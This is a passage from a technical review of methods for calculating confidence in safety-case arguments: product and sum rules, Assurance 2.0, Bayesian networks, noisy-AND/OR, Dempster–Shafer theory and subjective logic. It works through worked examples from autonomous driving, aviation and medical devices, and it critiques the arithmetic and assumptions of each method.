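$$\text{conf}(\text{goal}) \geq \prod_{i=1}^{n} \text{conf}(\text{subclaim}_i).$$

Without independence, the assessor can add the doubts. The goal can fail only if at least one subclaim fails, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

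$$\text{doubt}(\text{goal}) \leq \min\left(1, \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{doubt}(\text{subclaim}_i)\right).$$

This bound holds however the subclaims depend on one another. In the worst case, no two subclaims are ever false together, so the total doubt is the sum of the doubts in the individual subclaims.

Both results sink as the argument grows, even when every subclaim is 99% certain.

| Number of subclaims at 99% | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
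|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 95% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 80% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0% |

Some of this decline is correct. If a vehicle is safe only when a hundred separate things are true, and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, then at least one is probably false. But the rules also penalise good practice. Adding a second, independent test of the same claim lowers confidence, because it adds another number below 1 to multiply. Confidence also falls by almost nine percentage points when an author writes out three premises that an unexamined step always relied on and assigns each 97%.

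Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both rules. They now reserve them for special cases, because the rules always gave the top claim very low confidence and the result hardly depended on the argument.

### Soundness before arithmetic

Their replacement, published in December 2025, is the final stage of Assurance 2.0. Assessors first check that each step of the argument is logically valid, meaning that the subclaims and sideclaim together entail the claim above. They also check that the evidence and reasoning justify accepting all these claims as true. Nobody calculates a probability until the argument has passed these checks and developers have settled every defeater.

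A high number therefore cannot make up for an unsound argument. Bloomfield and Rushby want the number for narrower purposes, such as finding the weakest part of a sound argument, comparing two arguments, or deciding how much less evidence a less critical component needs. Aviation software, for instance, has five assurance levels, and developers could reasonably accept lower confidence at the lower ones. The calculation can also lead assessors to re-examine the logic if it shows that a claim they accepted as true is much less certain than the claims around it.

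The weakness of this order is that deciding a subclaim is "true" is already a judgement about confidence, and the method sets no numerical threshold for it. Two assessors who are both 85% sure of a subclaim could disagree about whether the argument is sound, and only one of them would then go on to the calculation.

### Four ways that subclaims can relate

In the logical argument, all subclaims count equally because every one must be true. But to calculate confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much of the doubt about the parent claim each subclaim removes. They picture the ways the parent claim could be false as an area, and each subclaim as a shape covering part of it. The formula depends on how the shapes are arranged.

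- Overlapping and independent: Testing and static analysis (examining code without running it) can both show that software contains no unreachable code. If the two methods fail independently, doubt remains only where both fail, so the assessor multiplies the doubts. Doubts of 5% and 10% leave 0.5%.
- Disjoint: Each subclaim covers its own share of the possible problems, such as one hazard or one operating condition. The assessor takes an average weighted by the shares. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the result is 90.5%.
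- Nested: One subclaim already covers everything that the others cover. The others add nothing, so the assessor uses the highest confidence.
- Sequential: Each subclaim matters only if the earlier ones are true. The assessor multiplies the first confidence by the second given the first, and so on.

The sequential rule fits an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, in which a company promises to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do so, it must detect a new attack, revise the safety case and then remove the system. With confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these stages, the product is about 22%, while summing the doubts gives a confidence of zero. The product is exact rather than a cautious approximation because each figure already assumes that the previous stage worked. The example also shows how much the soundness check matters, since a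 subclaim at 48% would hardly pass it.

### Six answers from the same three numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby apply their old and new formulas to one goal with three subclaims, which have probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the sequence, they assume that the second subclaim has a probability of 0.89 given the first, and that the third has a probability of 0.95 given the first two.

| Assumed relation | Calculation | Confidence in the goal |
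|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown (sum of doubts) | $1-(0.1+0.15+0.2)$ | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent (product) | $0.9\times0.85\times0.8$ | 0.612 |
| All needed, in sequence | $0.9\times0.89\times0.95$ | 0.761 |
| Disjoint, with equal shares (simple average) | $(0.9+0.85+0.8)/3$ | 0.85 |
| Nested | $\max(0.9,\,0.85,\,0.8)$ | 0.9 |
| Overlapping and independent | $1-0.1\times0.15\times0.2$ | 0.997 |

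The diagram would show the same goal and the same three arrows every time, but doubt about the goal ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150, depending only on what the assessor assumes about the relation.

The first three rows give the chance that all the subclaims are true, which can never exceed 0.8, the confidence in the weakest one. The last three results are higher because they give the chance that the goal is true, allowing for the possibility that it holds even if a subclaim fails. The inputs also differ in meaning, since 0.8 in the product is the chance that one necessary subclaim is true, while in the last row it is the confidence that one line of evidence would be enough on its own to establish the goal.

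Dependence between subclaims has opposite effects in the two halves of the table. When the goal needs every subclaim, a shared flaw makes them more likely to fail together, which raises the chance that all are true from 0.612 towards 0.8. When the subclaims are alternative checks, a shared flaw reduces the benefit of having several, and the probability falls from 0.997 towards 0.9. The effect is largest when each check is weak. Two subclaims at 49% give 74% if they are independent, but if their dependence is unknown, the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

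In the pedestrian example, G2 uses road recordings as evidence and G3 uses simulations of rare situations. If the two tests cover different situations, they are disjoint. If both could expose the same faults and fail for unrelated reasons, they are overlapping and independent. If engineers built the simulations from the recordings, they may be close to nested. With confidence of 0.9 in G2 and 0.8 in G3, the combined confidence is 0.98 if the tests are independent and 0.9 if they are nested, so the remaining doubt is five times as large in the nested case. The confidence argument at ACP1 is the natural place to justify which relationship is assumed.

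A weighted average is correct for a single event that must fall into exactly one class, such as meeting the next pedestrian either by day or at night. But Bloomfield and Rushby also offer the average for arguments over hazards, where the parent claim is often that every hazard is under control. That claim is false if even one hazard is not, so confidence in it cannot exceed confidence in the weakest subclaim. If confidence that each of twenty hazards is under control is 98%, the average is also 98%, but if the hazards are independent, the chance that all twenty are under control is only 67%.

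Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim can also make additional evidence appear to reduce confidence. In the unreachable-code example, testing alone gives 95% confidence and the two methods together give 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose 90% confidence that the methods are diverse, and multiply to get 89.5%, which is lower than for testing alone. The multiplication leaves out the case in which the methods are not diverse, where testing still gives 95% confidence. Including that case gives $0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 99.05\%$. An assessor who gets a result like 89.5% should treat it as a lower bound and check whether part of the evidence gives a higher one.

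### Bayesian networks for shared causes

Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian network for steps in which one hidden cause affects several subclaims by different amounts, because none of the four relations fits such steps. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is an uncertain proposition and each arrow shows a direct dependence. Every node has a table giving its probability for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Software calculates how learning one fact changes the other probabilities.

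Their example is the claim that a program is correct because it passed its tests. Developers write the program from a specification, and testers use the same specification to build the "test oracle", which decides whether each output is right. If the specification is wrong, the program is probably wrong and so is the oracle, so the test may approve behaviour it should reject. The diagram of the argument shows the specification, the oracle and the test result as three separate boxes below the claim, without showing this connection.

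Bloomfield and Rushby add a node for how testable the specification is, meaning how likely tests derived from it are to show whether it matches people's informal requirements.

| Proposition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The specification is correct | 99% |
| The program is correct, if the specification is correct / incorrect | 99% / 50% |
| Testability is high, if the specification is correct / incorrect | 95% / 20% |
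| The oracle is correct, given a correct specification with high / low testability | 99% / 70% |
| The oracle is correct, given an incorrect specification with high / low testability | 2% / 1% |
| A correct program passes, with a correct / bad oracle | 100% / 50% |
| An incorrect program passes, with a correct / bad oracle | 5% / 30% |

They then compare testing under any specification with testing only when testability is high.

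| Result | Any specification | High testability required |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect program passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| A correct program passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| The program is correct, given that it passed | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| The program is correct, given that it failed | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The testability requirement helps mainly by making a bad oracle less likely. Given the inputs, an incorrect program has a bad oracle about 35% of the time when any specification is allowed, but only about 10% of the time when testability is high. A pass is therefore better evidence that the program is correct. Without the requirement, a correct program is about three times as likely to pass as an incorrect one, and with it, about seven and a half times as likely.

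These figures illustrate a method and do not measure any real test programme. Bloomfield and Rushby call their inputs "plucked from the air", and the results do not quite match them. With a 30% chance that an incorrect program passes a bad oracle, the first row should read 13.7% falling to 7.6%. The reported 33.07% and 13.33% require a chance of about 86%. Both versions show an improvement, but the mismatch shows how easily a wrong table entry can go unnoticed when software does the arithmetic. The last two rows also depend heavily on the starting point. The inputs make the program 98.5% likely to be correct before testing, so a pass under any specification adds only one percentage point.

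For comparison, Bloomfield and Rushby assign confidences of 92% to the oracle, 97% to the test result and 99% to the specification in the argument diagram, and average them to get 96%. Supporting the oracle with reviews and evidence about testability raises the average to 98%. The average identifies the same weak point, but it cannot show what a failed test would mean or how one bad specification undermines two boxes.

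A similar network could represent the route-selection deficit in the pedestrian example. A node for route selection, with arrows to the training data and the test data, would show how a single oversight can both make the detector worse and hide the fault. But somebody has to think to add that node, because GSN arrows show support, not dependence. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no tool can derive a useful network from the argument alone. They recommend their simple formulas as the default, with a network only for steps whose subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways.

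### A network that follows the GSN argument

An earlier proposal, *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* by Denney, Pai and Habli, did take its network largely from the argument. They worked on an experimental unmanned aircraft at NASA, and were dissatisfied with confidence arguments written in words because a regulator would have to rely on one qualitative argument to judge another. Their claim is that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The evidence for this claim is wind-tunnel calibration of an air-data probe, the probe's datasheets, an expert review of the formula, and a computer-generated proof that the code implements the specification.

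Denney and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty. Three concern the probe readings, the specification and the implementation. The other two, whether the subclaims are sufficient and whether the context is appropriate, correspond closely to two kinds of assurance claim point. Each source becomes one or more nodes with five states from "very low" to "very high", each covering a fifth of the range from 0 to 1. The assessor describes each basic node with a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 1. Its centre is the assessor's confidence, and its width shows how firmly the assessor holds it. Higher nodes are weighted averages of the nodes that feed them. For example, confidence in the computation centres on the average of confidence in the proof and confidence in the specification.

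The method can combine measured data with expert opinion, and it produces a probability distribution over confidence levels instead of a single number. Graydon and Holloway rebuilt the example for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They found a 64% probability that confidence in the claim was "high", 23% that it was "very high" and 12.5% that it was "medium", which is very close to the original figures.

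However, a weighted average cannot represent that a part is essential to the system. In the reconstruction, the probe's reliability carries a quarter of the weight, so even certainty that the probe fails too often would remove at most a quarter of the confidence. The network also adds little information to the argument, since its arrows mostly follow the GSN arrows in reverse. Bloomfield and Rushby object that it therefore has the complexity of a Bayesian network without the main benefit, modelling how subclaims depend on one another. Denney and colleagues leave open how to justify the weights and the independence assumptions, and how to deal with dependence between separate lines of argument.

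Two of the same researchers later worked on machine learning. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) extended their numerical measures from single learned components to whole systems that contain them.

### Noisy-AND and noisy-OR

Chris Hobbs and Martin Lloyd proposed using a Bayesian network as the argument itself, without a separate diagram. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes using a GSN version of the argument for outside auditors, who expected that format, and a Bayesian network to convince the company's own safety engineers. The network could express doubt and give different parts of the argument different emphasis.

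A node with ten premises that are each true or false needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, which nobody can fill in sensibly. Hobbs and Lloyd suggest two functions that need only one number per premise and one more for the node. In a noisy-AND, each missing premise reduces the chance of the conclusion by a fixed factor and does not rule it out:

$$P(X) = (1-k)\prod_{i\ \text{false}}(1-p_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is how much the conclusion $X$ depends on premise $i$, and $k$ is the chance that $X$ is false even when all the premises are true. A noisy-OR is for alternatives. Each true premise has its own chance $p_i$ of establishing the conclusion, and $k$ is now the chance that $X$ is true with no support at all:

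$$P(X) = 1-(1-k)\prod_{i\ \text{true}}(1-p_i).$$

With $k=0$, this is the same calculation as multiplying doubts for independent, overlapping subclaims.

Graydon and Holloway reproduce part of an example about a product's safety manual. The conclusion is that developers have the information they need to build an application. It depends on the manual defining the development constraints (80% likely), the product's scope (80%) and the system's safe state (certain). If only the constraints are missing, the conclusion still has a 40% chance of being true, and if only the scope is missing, 60%. The total is

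$$(0.8+0.2\times0.4)\times(0.8+0.2\times0.6) = 0.88\times0.92 = 80.96\%.$$

An ordinary AND would give 64%. The extra 17 percentage points come entirely from credit for incomplete manuals, and Hobbs and Lloyd give no method for deciding how much credit each omission deserves.

Since the author draws the network directly, it can include a shared cause, such as one careless writer responsible for two sections of the manual. The two functions are less flexible because they give each missing premise the same effect whatever else is missing. A noisy-AND therefore cannot represent two sections where losing either one is harmless but losing both is serious.

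### A lower bound with the inference made explicit

The model of Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, gives no such credit. They define belief in a claim as the probability that the partly unknown system satisfies it, given the evidence and the definitions in the context. In principle, the probability of a conclusion is a sum over every combination of true and false premises. Nešić and colleagues keep only the combination in which every premise is true and the inference rule is valid, and count the rest as zero. For a conclusion $q$, premises $p_1,\dots,p_n$, inference rule $r$, context $K$ and evidence $E$,

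$$P(q\mid K,E) \;\geq\; P(q\mid r,p_1,\dots,p_n,K)\;P(r\mid K)\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(p_i\mid K,E).$$

The first factor measures whether the stated premises are the ones the rule requires, and it drops close to zero if one is missing. The second factor is belief in the inference rule, and it equals 1 if the rule is proved or a relevant standard prescribes it. The last part is the product rule, assuming the premises are independent given the evidence.

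The formula requires stricter GSN than the standard does. Goals may not connect directly to other goals, every strategy needs a justification, and every use of evidence needs a linked claim that addresses a way the evidence might be wrong. Following these rules is useful even for an author who never calculates confidence. The pedestrian fragment breaks all three, so its author would have to insert a strategy below G1, justify it, and argue explicitly that the labels in Sn1 are reliable.

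In their example, Nešić and colleagues assign 0.90 to an inference from a review, 0.95 to one from testing and 0.99 to one from formal verification. They also assign 0.99 to each of four claims about tools and staff. With two hazards, the lower bound on belief that the system is safe is 0.81. Each added hazard multiplies this bound by about 0.98, so with twenty hazards it is 0.56.

Bloomfield and Rushby gave up the product rule because of this kind of decline. Nešić and colleagues consider the decline realistic, since a system with twenty imperfectly controlled hazards has more ways to be unsafe than a system with two. They are right when the claim is that every hazard is under control. But the formula also treats a second, independent line of reasoning for the same conclusion as one more thing that has to be true, because Nešić and colleagues consider any premise the conclusion doesn't need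 to be an error in the argument.

Two hypothetical cases show how much the methods differ. In the first, a goal needs three premises, two certainly true and one certainly false. In the second, a goal has three independent lines of support, each of which alone would give 0.9 confidence in the goal.

| Method | One necessary premise is false | Three independent supports at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted average | 0.67 | 0.9 |
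| Noisy-AND (first case, 40% credit) or noisy-OR (second) | 0.4 | 0.999 |
| Lower bound with explicit inference | 0 | 0.729 |
| Assurance 2.0, 2025 method | No calculation, because the argument is unsound | 0.999 |

The correct answers are 0 and 0.999. The noisy functions can produce both only if whoever builds the network recognises that the missing premise is essential and sets its credit to zero. The average is wrong in both cases. The lower bound is true in the second case but far too low to be informative.

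A low result from the explicit-inference model can therefore come from a weak argument or from a large one. Nešić and colleagues accept that the level of belief needed to approve a system must vary with its complexity. They suggest setting this level by calculating the belief for a system already known to be safe, but leave the method to future work. Few such systems exist for driverless vehicles, so an assessor would have little basis for deciding whether a belief of 0.56 is enough, but could still use the model to find which premise most limits the belief.

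## Separating disbelief from ignorance

An assessor might give a claim a probability of 0.5 because it failed half of a hundred tests, or because nobody has tested it. Probability theory can distinguish these cases by using a distribution, which is narrow in the first case and wide in the second. Methods that pass a single probability from each claim to the next lose this distinction at the first step. Dempster–Shafer theory and subjective logic keep it by representing ignorance with a separate number.

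### Belief masses

In Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, an assessor divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of possibilities. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of an observer who assigns 0.2 to an indicator light being "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to "on or off". The 0.3 represents ignorance, and the observer doesn't have to split it between "on" and "off".

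Belief in "on" is therefore 0.2. Its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in "off", is 0.5. The gap between the two shows how much the observer doesn't know. For a claim that must be true or false, the three masses are belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

Not every method built on the theory uses all three masses. Guiochet and colleagues assume that the bottom items of a GSN graph cannot be false, so they set disbelief to zero. The two remaining masses sum to 1, which reduces the assessment to a single number again. An assessor who finds counter-evidence has nowhere to record it.

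### Subjective opinions

Subjective logic, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, describes a claim with an opinion $(b, d, u, a)$. Belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$ sum to 1, and the base rate $a$ is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence. With $r$ favourable observations, $s$ unfavourable ones and a prior weight $W$, usually 2,

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

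The expected probability of the claim is $b+au$. With $a=0.5$ and $W=2$, the formulas give these results:

| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 49 successes, 49 failures | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 8 successes, no failures | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 98 successes, no failures | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

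The first two rows show the two meanings of 0.5. In the last two rows, more successes of the same kind reduce the uncertainty from 0.20 to 0.02. Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1, with parameters $\alpha=r+aW$ and $\beta=s+(1-a)W$. The distribution narrows as observations accumulate.

The base rate has little effect on the expected probability when uncertainty is low, but largely determines it when uncertainty is high. A base rate of 0.5 gives an untested vehicle an even chance of being safe, which is optimistic.

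### What the counts leave out

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) applies the formulas to a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives an opinion of (0.956, 0.043, 0.001) on the claim about its performance.

This calculation treats the detection rate as if it were belief in the claim. It assigns a belief of 0.956 both to the claim that the detector finds at least 90% of cones, which is almost certainly true given the test, and to the claim that it finds at least 99%, which is almost certainly false. That belief applies to whether the detector will find the next cone. To form an opinion about a threshold, an author has to calculate how much of the beta distribution lies above it.

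The uncertainty figure also depends only on the number of observations. A test on 100,000 pedestrians in summer gives an uncertainty of about 0.00002, however little anyone knows about winter. Herd and Heinemann address this by adding uncertainty to the cone opinion by hand, to allow for doubts about data quality. This adjustment can outweigh the effect of the counts. If an assessor moves a fifth of the belief to uncertainty, 98 successes out of 98 give a belief of 0.78, and 100,000 out of 100,000 give only 0.80.

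### A GSN graph as a network of opinions

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extend subjective logic from single claims to whole GSN graphs in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. They assign an opinion to every goal, solution and assumption, and treat the arrows between them as calculations.

For a "supported by" arrow from a conclusion $C$ to its support $P$, the calculation is "conditional deduction". The author supplies one opinion about $C$ for the case where $P$ is true and another for the case where $P$ is false, and may take these from the confidence argument at an assurance claim point. Conditional deduction then weights the two opinions by the opinion on $P$.

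If a goal has several supports, the author first combines them in a way that fits the strategy:

- Conjunction, if every subgoal must be true.
- Disjunction, if any one subgoal is enough.
- Fusion, if the subgoals are separate bodies of evidence about the same claim. Cumulative fusion adds up the observations behind independent sources, and averaging fusion is for sources that depend on each other.

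Their example has a top goal G1 that needs both G2 and G3 (these labels have nothing to do with the pedestrian example). G4 and G5 are independent support for G2, and G6 and G7 are alternative ways to achieve G3. Three solutions, Sn1 to Sn3, support G4, G6 and G7, while G5 has no evidence yet. For every link, the opinion on the conclusion is (0.95, 0, 0.05) if its support is true and (0, 1, 0) if it is false. With these values, the results for a single link come down to

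$$b_C=0.95\,b_P,\qquad d_C=d_P,\qquad u_C=u_P+0.05\,b_P.$$

In the case that Herd and colleagues call "partial confidence", the opinions travel up the graph as follows.

| Element | How it is calculated | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sn1 | Input | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sn2 | Input | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sn3 | Input | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| G4 | Link from Sn1 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
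| G5 | No evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G6 | Link from Sn2 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| G7 | Link from Sn3 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| G2 | Fusion of G4 and G5, then a link | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| G3 | G6 or G7, then a link | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| G1 | G2 and G3, then a link | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

At G3, belief that at least one alternative works is $0.76+0.57-0.76\times0.57\approx0.90$, and the link reduces it to 0.85. The disbelief of 0.30 in Sn3 shrinks to 0.05 because G6 offers another way to achieve G3. At G1, belief in both subgoals is about 0.78, more than the product $0.82\times0.85\approx0.70$, because the operator uses the base rates to count part of the uncertainty as belief. The last link reduces this belief to 0.74.

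With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability of G1 is about 0.85. The opinion also shows that most of the remaining doubt is ignorance, which an author could reduce by finding evidence for G5 or better reasons for the links.

The effect of G5 also depends on how the strategy is read. Fusing G5's empty opinion with G4's leaves G4's unchanged, so belief in the combined support for G2 is about 0.86. If G2 needed both subgoals, that belief would be about 0.29. The graph looks the same either way, so an assessor has to infer from the strategy's wording whether G2 needs both.

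The links reduce confidence even when the evidence is perfect. With full belief in all three solutions, G1 gets only (0.86, 0, 0.14), and a chain of ten such links would reduce full belief to 0.60. Bloomfield and Rushby disliked the same decline in the product rule, but here the lost belief becomes uncertainty instead of counting against the claim.

### Assumptions as conditions

Herd and colleagues treat a goal with an assumption as a conditional claim, so the table's figure for G1 means "G1, if assumption A1 is true". An author can keep the condition up the graph, or remove it by deduction, using an opinion on A1. After removing it, the author marks the assumption as used so that nobody discounts for it twice.

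They also vary the opinion on A1, and find that lower confidence in the assumption makes the result for G1 less certain. However, the case they label "full uncertainty" has the values (0, 1, 0), which mean total disbelief. If G1 depends on A1, knowing that A1 is false means rejecting G1, while knowing nothing about A1 should leave G1 mostly uncertain. In the pedestrian example, this is the difference between discovering that the test data don't represent the operating domain and never having checked.

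The links can introduce a similar confusion. The setting (0, 1, 0) makes a goal false whenever its support is false. This is right for a necessary subgoal, but an untrustworthy test report usually leaves a goal unproven rather than false. If the disbelief of 0.30 in Sn3 means that the report may be wrong, most of it should become uncertainty in G7. Authors can do this by choosing (0, 0, 1) for the case where the evidence is bad, although Herd and colleagues recommend high disbelief as the cautious choice when data are sparse.

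### What experts have to supply

Even this small graph needs 13 conditional opinions, two for each of its six support steps and one for G1 in case A1 is false. Herd and colleagues avoid most of the work by using the same pair for every support step, but in a real case each opinion would need its own justification. They list the number of conditionals as an open problem. They suggest counting past cases when data exist, and asking experts to choose from calibrated verbal categories when they don't.

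Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, pay more attention to how experts give their judgements. They write the relation between premises and conclusion as logical expressions, attach belief masses to each expression, and derive a formula for the conclusion. According to Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a doctoral thesis that reviews such methods, an expert places each item of evidence on two five-point scales:

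- a decision, from rejectable to acceptable
- confidence in that decision, from none to complete

The method forbids some combinations, such as "fully acceptable" with no confidence. To see why, suppose both scales run evenly from 0 to 1, confidence equals $b+d$, and the decision equals $(1+b-d)/2$. An expert who chooses the second-highest level on both scales (0.75) then has the opinion (0.625, 0.125, 0.25). But a decision of 1 with a confidence of 0.25 would require negative disbelief.

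The even spacing is doubtful. Diemert describes an earlier survey by Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski in which people placed the verbal levels at uneven distances, so the step from "high" to "very high" differed in size from the next step up.

The expert also gives two parameters for each premise, one for how far its truth supports the conclusion and one for how far its falsity counts against the conclusion. These play the same role as Herd and colleagues' two conditional opinions. The method has rules for a single premise, for conjunction and for disjunction, and a "hybrid" rule for premises that each give some support but give more together. The hybrid rule suits the pedestrian example well because road tests and simulations each give some support alone. The method is demanding, however, because some rules need two more parameters for the premises as a group, so a goal with two subgoals could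 need six.

Idmessaoud and colleagues also offer a version without numbers. The abstract of a related paper, *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation*, explains that the numbers are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". If an expert's judgement is "fairly confident", writing 0.75 adds precision the expert never had.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) use only the values "true", "false" and "uncertain" in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*. An assessor may call a claim true or false if the evidence points clearly one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and both its source and its method are trustworthy. Without such strong knowledge, the claim is uncertain unless somebody can control it as an assumption. If the justification for a step is false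 or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, whatever the values of its subclaims.

This method keeps disbelief and ignorance apart with far less work. But one uncertain justification near the top makes the whole case uncertain, and the result doesn't show which of several gaps matters most. Hafver and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they think nobody should approve an argument that still has uncertainties. They have not yet tested the method on a real case.

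### Turning defeater counts into opinions

Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, take the Baconian counts from eliminative argumentation and use the number of defeaters removed as $\alpha$ and the number remaining as $\beta$. Jøsang's conversion then turns the beta distribution into an opinion. For example, beta(8, 2) becomes a belief of 0.7, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2.

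Their example is an X-ray scanner that must not give people too much radiation. Its software has a count of 11|13, and its hardware interlock, a separate safety device, has 5|17. Adding the counts gives 16|30, or beta(16, 14), which converts to about (0.50, 0.43, 0.07).

Duan and colleagues then give more weight to the software, which raises the total to 43.5|61. They also point out that an overdose requires both software and hardware to fail, so they replace the sum with a disjunction and take the stronger branch, 11|13. These two revisions raise the expected probability from 0.53 to 0.71 and then to 0.85 without removing any more defeaters. The second revision makes sense if the claim is that no overdose will occur, but it doesn't support the claim at the top of their GSN graph, that all causes of an overdose have been eliminated.

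The more basic problem is that the conversion counts an open defeater as evidence against the claim. A count of 0|4, which means only that four defeaters are open, becomes beta(0, 4), which puts all the probability at zero, as if the claim were certainly false. A count of 2|2 becomes complete certainty that the claim is true, even though only two defeaters were listed. A better conversion would count removed defeaters as favourable observations and confirmed ones as unfavourable, and treat open ones as uncertainty.

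*Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, from the Munich research institute fortiss, describes a working implementation of the method in the modelling software AutoFOCUS. The tool shows the count on each GSN goal in a colour between red for disbelief and green for belief.

### Defeaters that move belief

Diemert observes that "confidence" is a problematic term once an argument includes defeaters, because zero confidence suggests that nobody knows whether a claim is true, whereas a valid defeater may show that it is false. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), which Diemert co-authored, defines operators specifically for defeaters.

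The "refuting challenger" moves belief in the target to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. The "skeptical challenger", judging by its name, presumably moves belief to uncertainty instead. Suppose a claim has the opinion (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), giving belief, disbelief and uncertainty in that order, and a challenge removes half the belief. The result is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) if that belief becomes disbelief and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) if it becomes uncertainty.

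Whether a defeater increases disbelief or uncertainty should depend on its type. A rebutting defeater, such as late detection on unlit roads, should increase disbelief, while an undermining one, such as faulty test labels, should mainly increase uncertainty.

Herd and Heinemann use the refuting operator to update the cone detector's safety case during driving. A monitor checks ten camera frames at a time and records a violation for every frame in which the detector misses at least half the cones in range. The update fuses the ten results with the existing opinion, then challenges the outcome with the violations. Each violation therefore counts twice, which Herd and Heinemann intend because they want a prompt warning more than an exact Bayesian update. In their simulations, belief falls quickly after violations and recovers slowly.

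The successes are less convincing. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a hundred successful frames may amount to one observation of one row of cones. The published monitor also counts a frame with no cones in range as a success, so driving along an empty road increases confidence in cone detection. An operator could fix both problems by counting only frames that contain cones and treating each group of cones as one observation.

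### Conflicting evidence and shared data

Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their masses, discarding the combinations that contradict each other, and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. The rescaling can produce absurd results, as Lotfi Zadeh showed with a counterexample. In an adapted version, two experts explain why a detector missed a pedestrian. One assigns 0.99 to a dirty lens and 0.01 to a software fault, while the other assigns 0.99 to glare and 0.01 to a software fault. The software fault is the only explanation they share. Its combined mass is 0.0001, which rescaling raises to 1, even though both experts thought a software fault very unlikely.

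A small allowance for ignorance prevents this. If each expert lowers the favoured cause to 0.98 and assigns 0.01 to "any of the three", the software fault gets only 1.5%, and the lens and glare get 49% each. But even a sensible combined figure can hide a conflict. Suppose one team reports that a detector passed 18 tests out of 18, and another reports that it failed 18 out of 18 for the same requirement. Both Dempster's rule and cumulative fusion give about (0.47, 0.47, 0.05), which looks like well-tested, mediocre performance. It is much more likely that one team made a mistake or the tests differed, so an assessor should investigate before combining the results.

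Shared data cause the opposite problem by making agreement look stronger than it is. Suppose an author calculates two measures from the same 98 successful tests and fuses them as independent evidence. The formulas count 196 successes, and the uncertainty falls from 0.02 to 0.01 without any new test. Averaging fusion would leave it at 0.02, but the author has to notice the overlap to choose that method. Herd and colleagues accept that real arguments often violate the independence assumption, since several measures may use the same dataset or model. They leave a systematic treatment to future work, though a Bayesian network can already represent such a shared cause.

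### Where the extra numbers belong

Bloomfield and Rushby find such methods plausible for judging evidence but object to using them further up the argument. They say that part of a safety case consists of logical reasoning, which belief masses represent poorly. They think the methods are an attempt to judge logical soundness, unresolved objections and the strength of the argument all at once. Assessors using Assurance 2.0 settle the first two before they judge strength, so the finished argument has no disbelief left to calculate.

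The objection is strong for a case that is ready for approval. If a necessary subgoal has a disbelief of 0.3, the author should investigate it before anyone combines it with other numbers. The example with G1 confirms the danger, because the top goal reached a belief of 0.74 even though nobody had supplied any evidence for G5.

Subjective logic is best justified when the safety argument is still changing. Herd and Heinemann accept that ordinary probability can also represent uncertainty about a probability, but they value subjective logic because it shows that uncertainty at every claim, has standard rules for combining opinions, and records how each result from the road affected the argument. An operator could, for example, require a review whenever disbelief in a claim exceeds a limit.

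During development, the distinction also helps engineers decide what to do next. Two pedestrian-detection goals can both have an expected probability of 0.5, but one at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) needs more testing, while one at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) needs a better detector or a narrower operating domain.

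## Whether calculated confidence can be trusted

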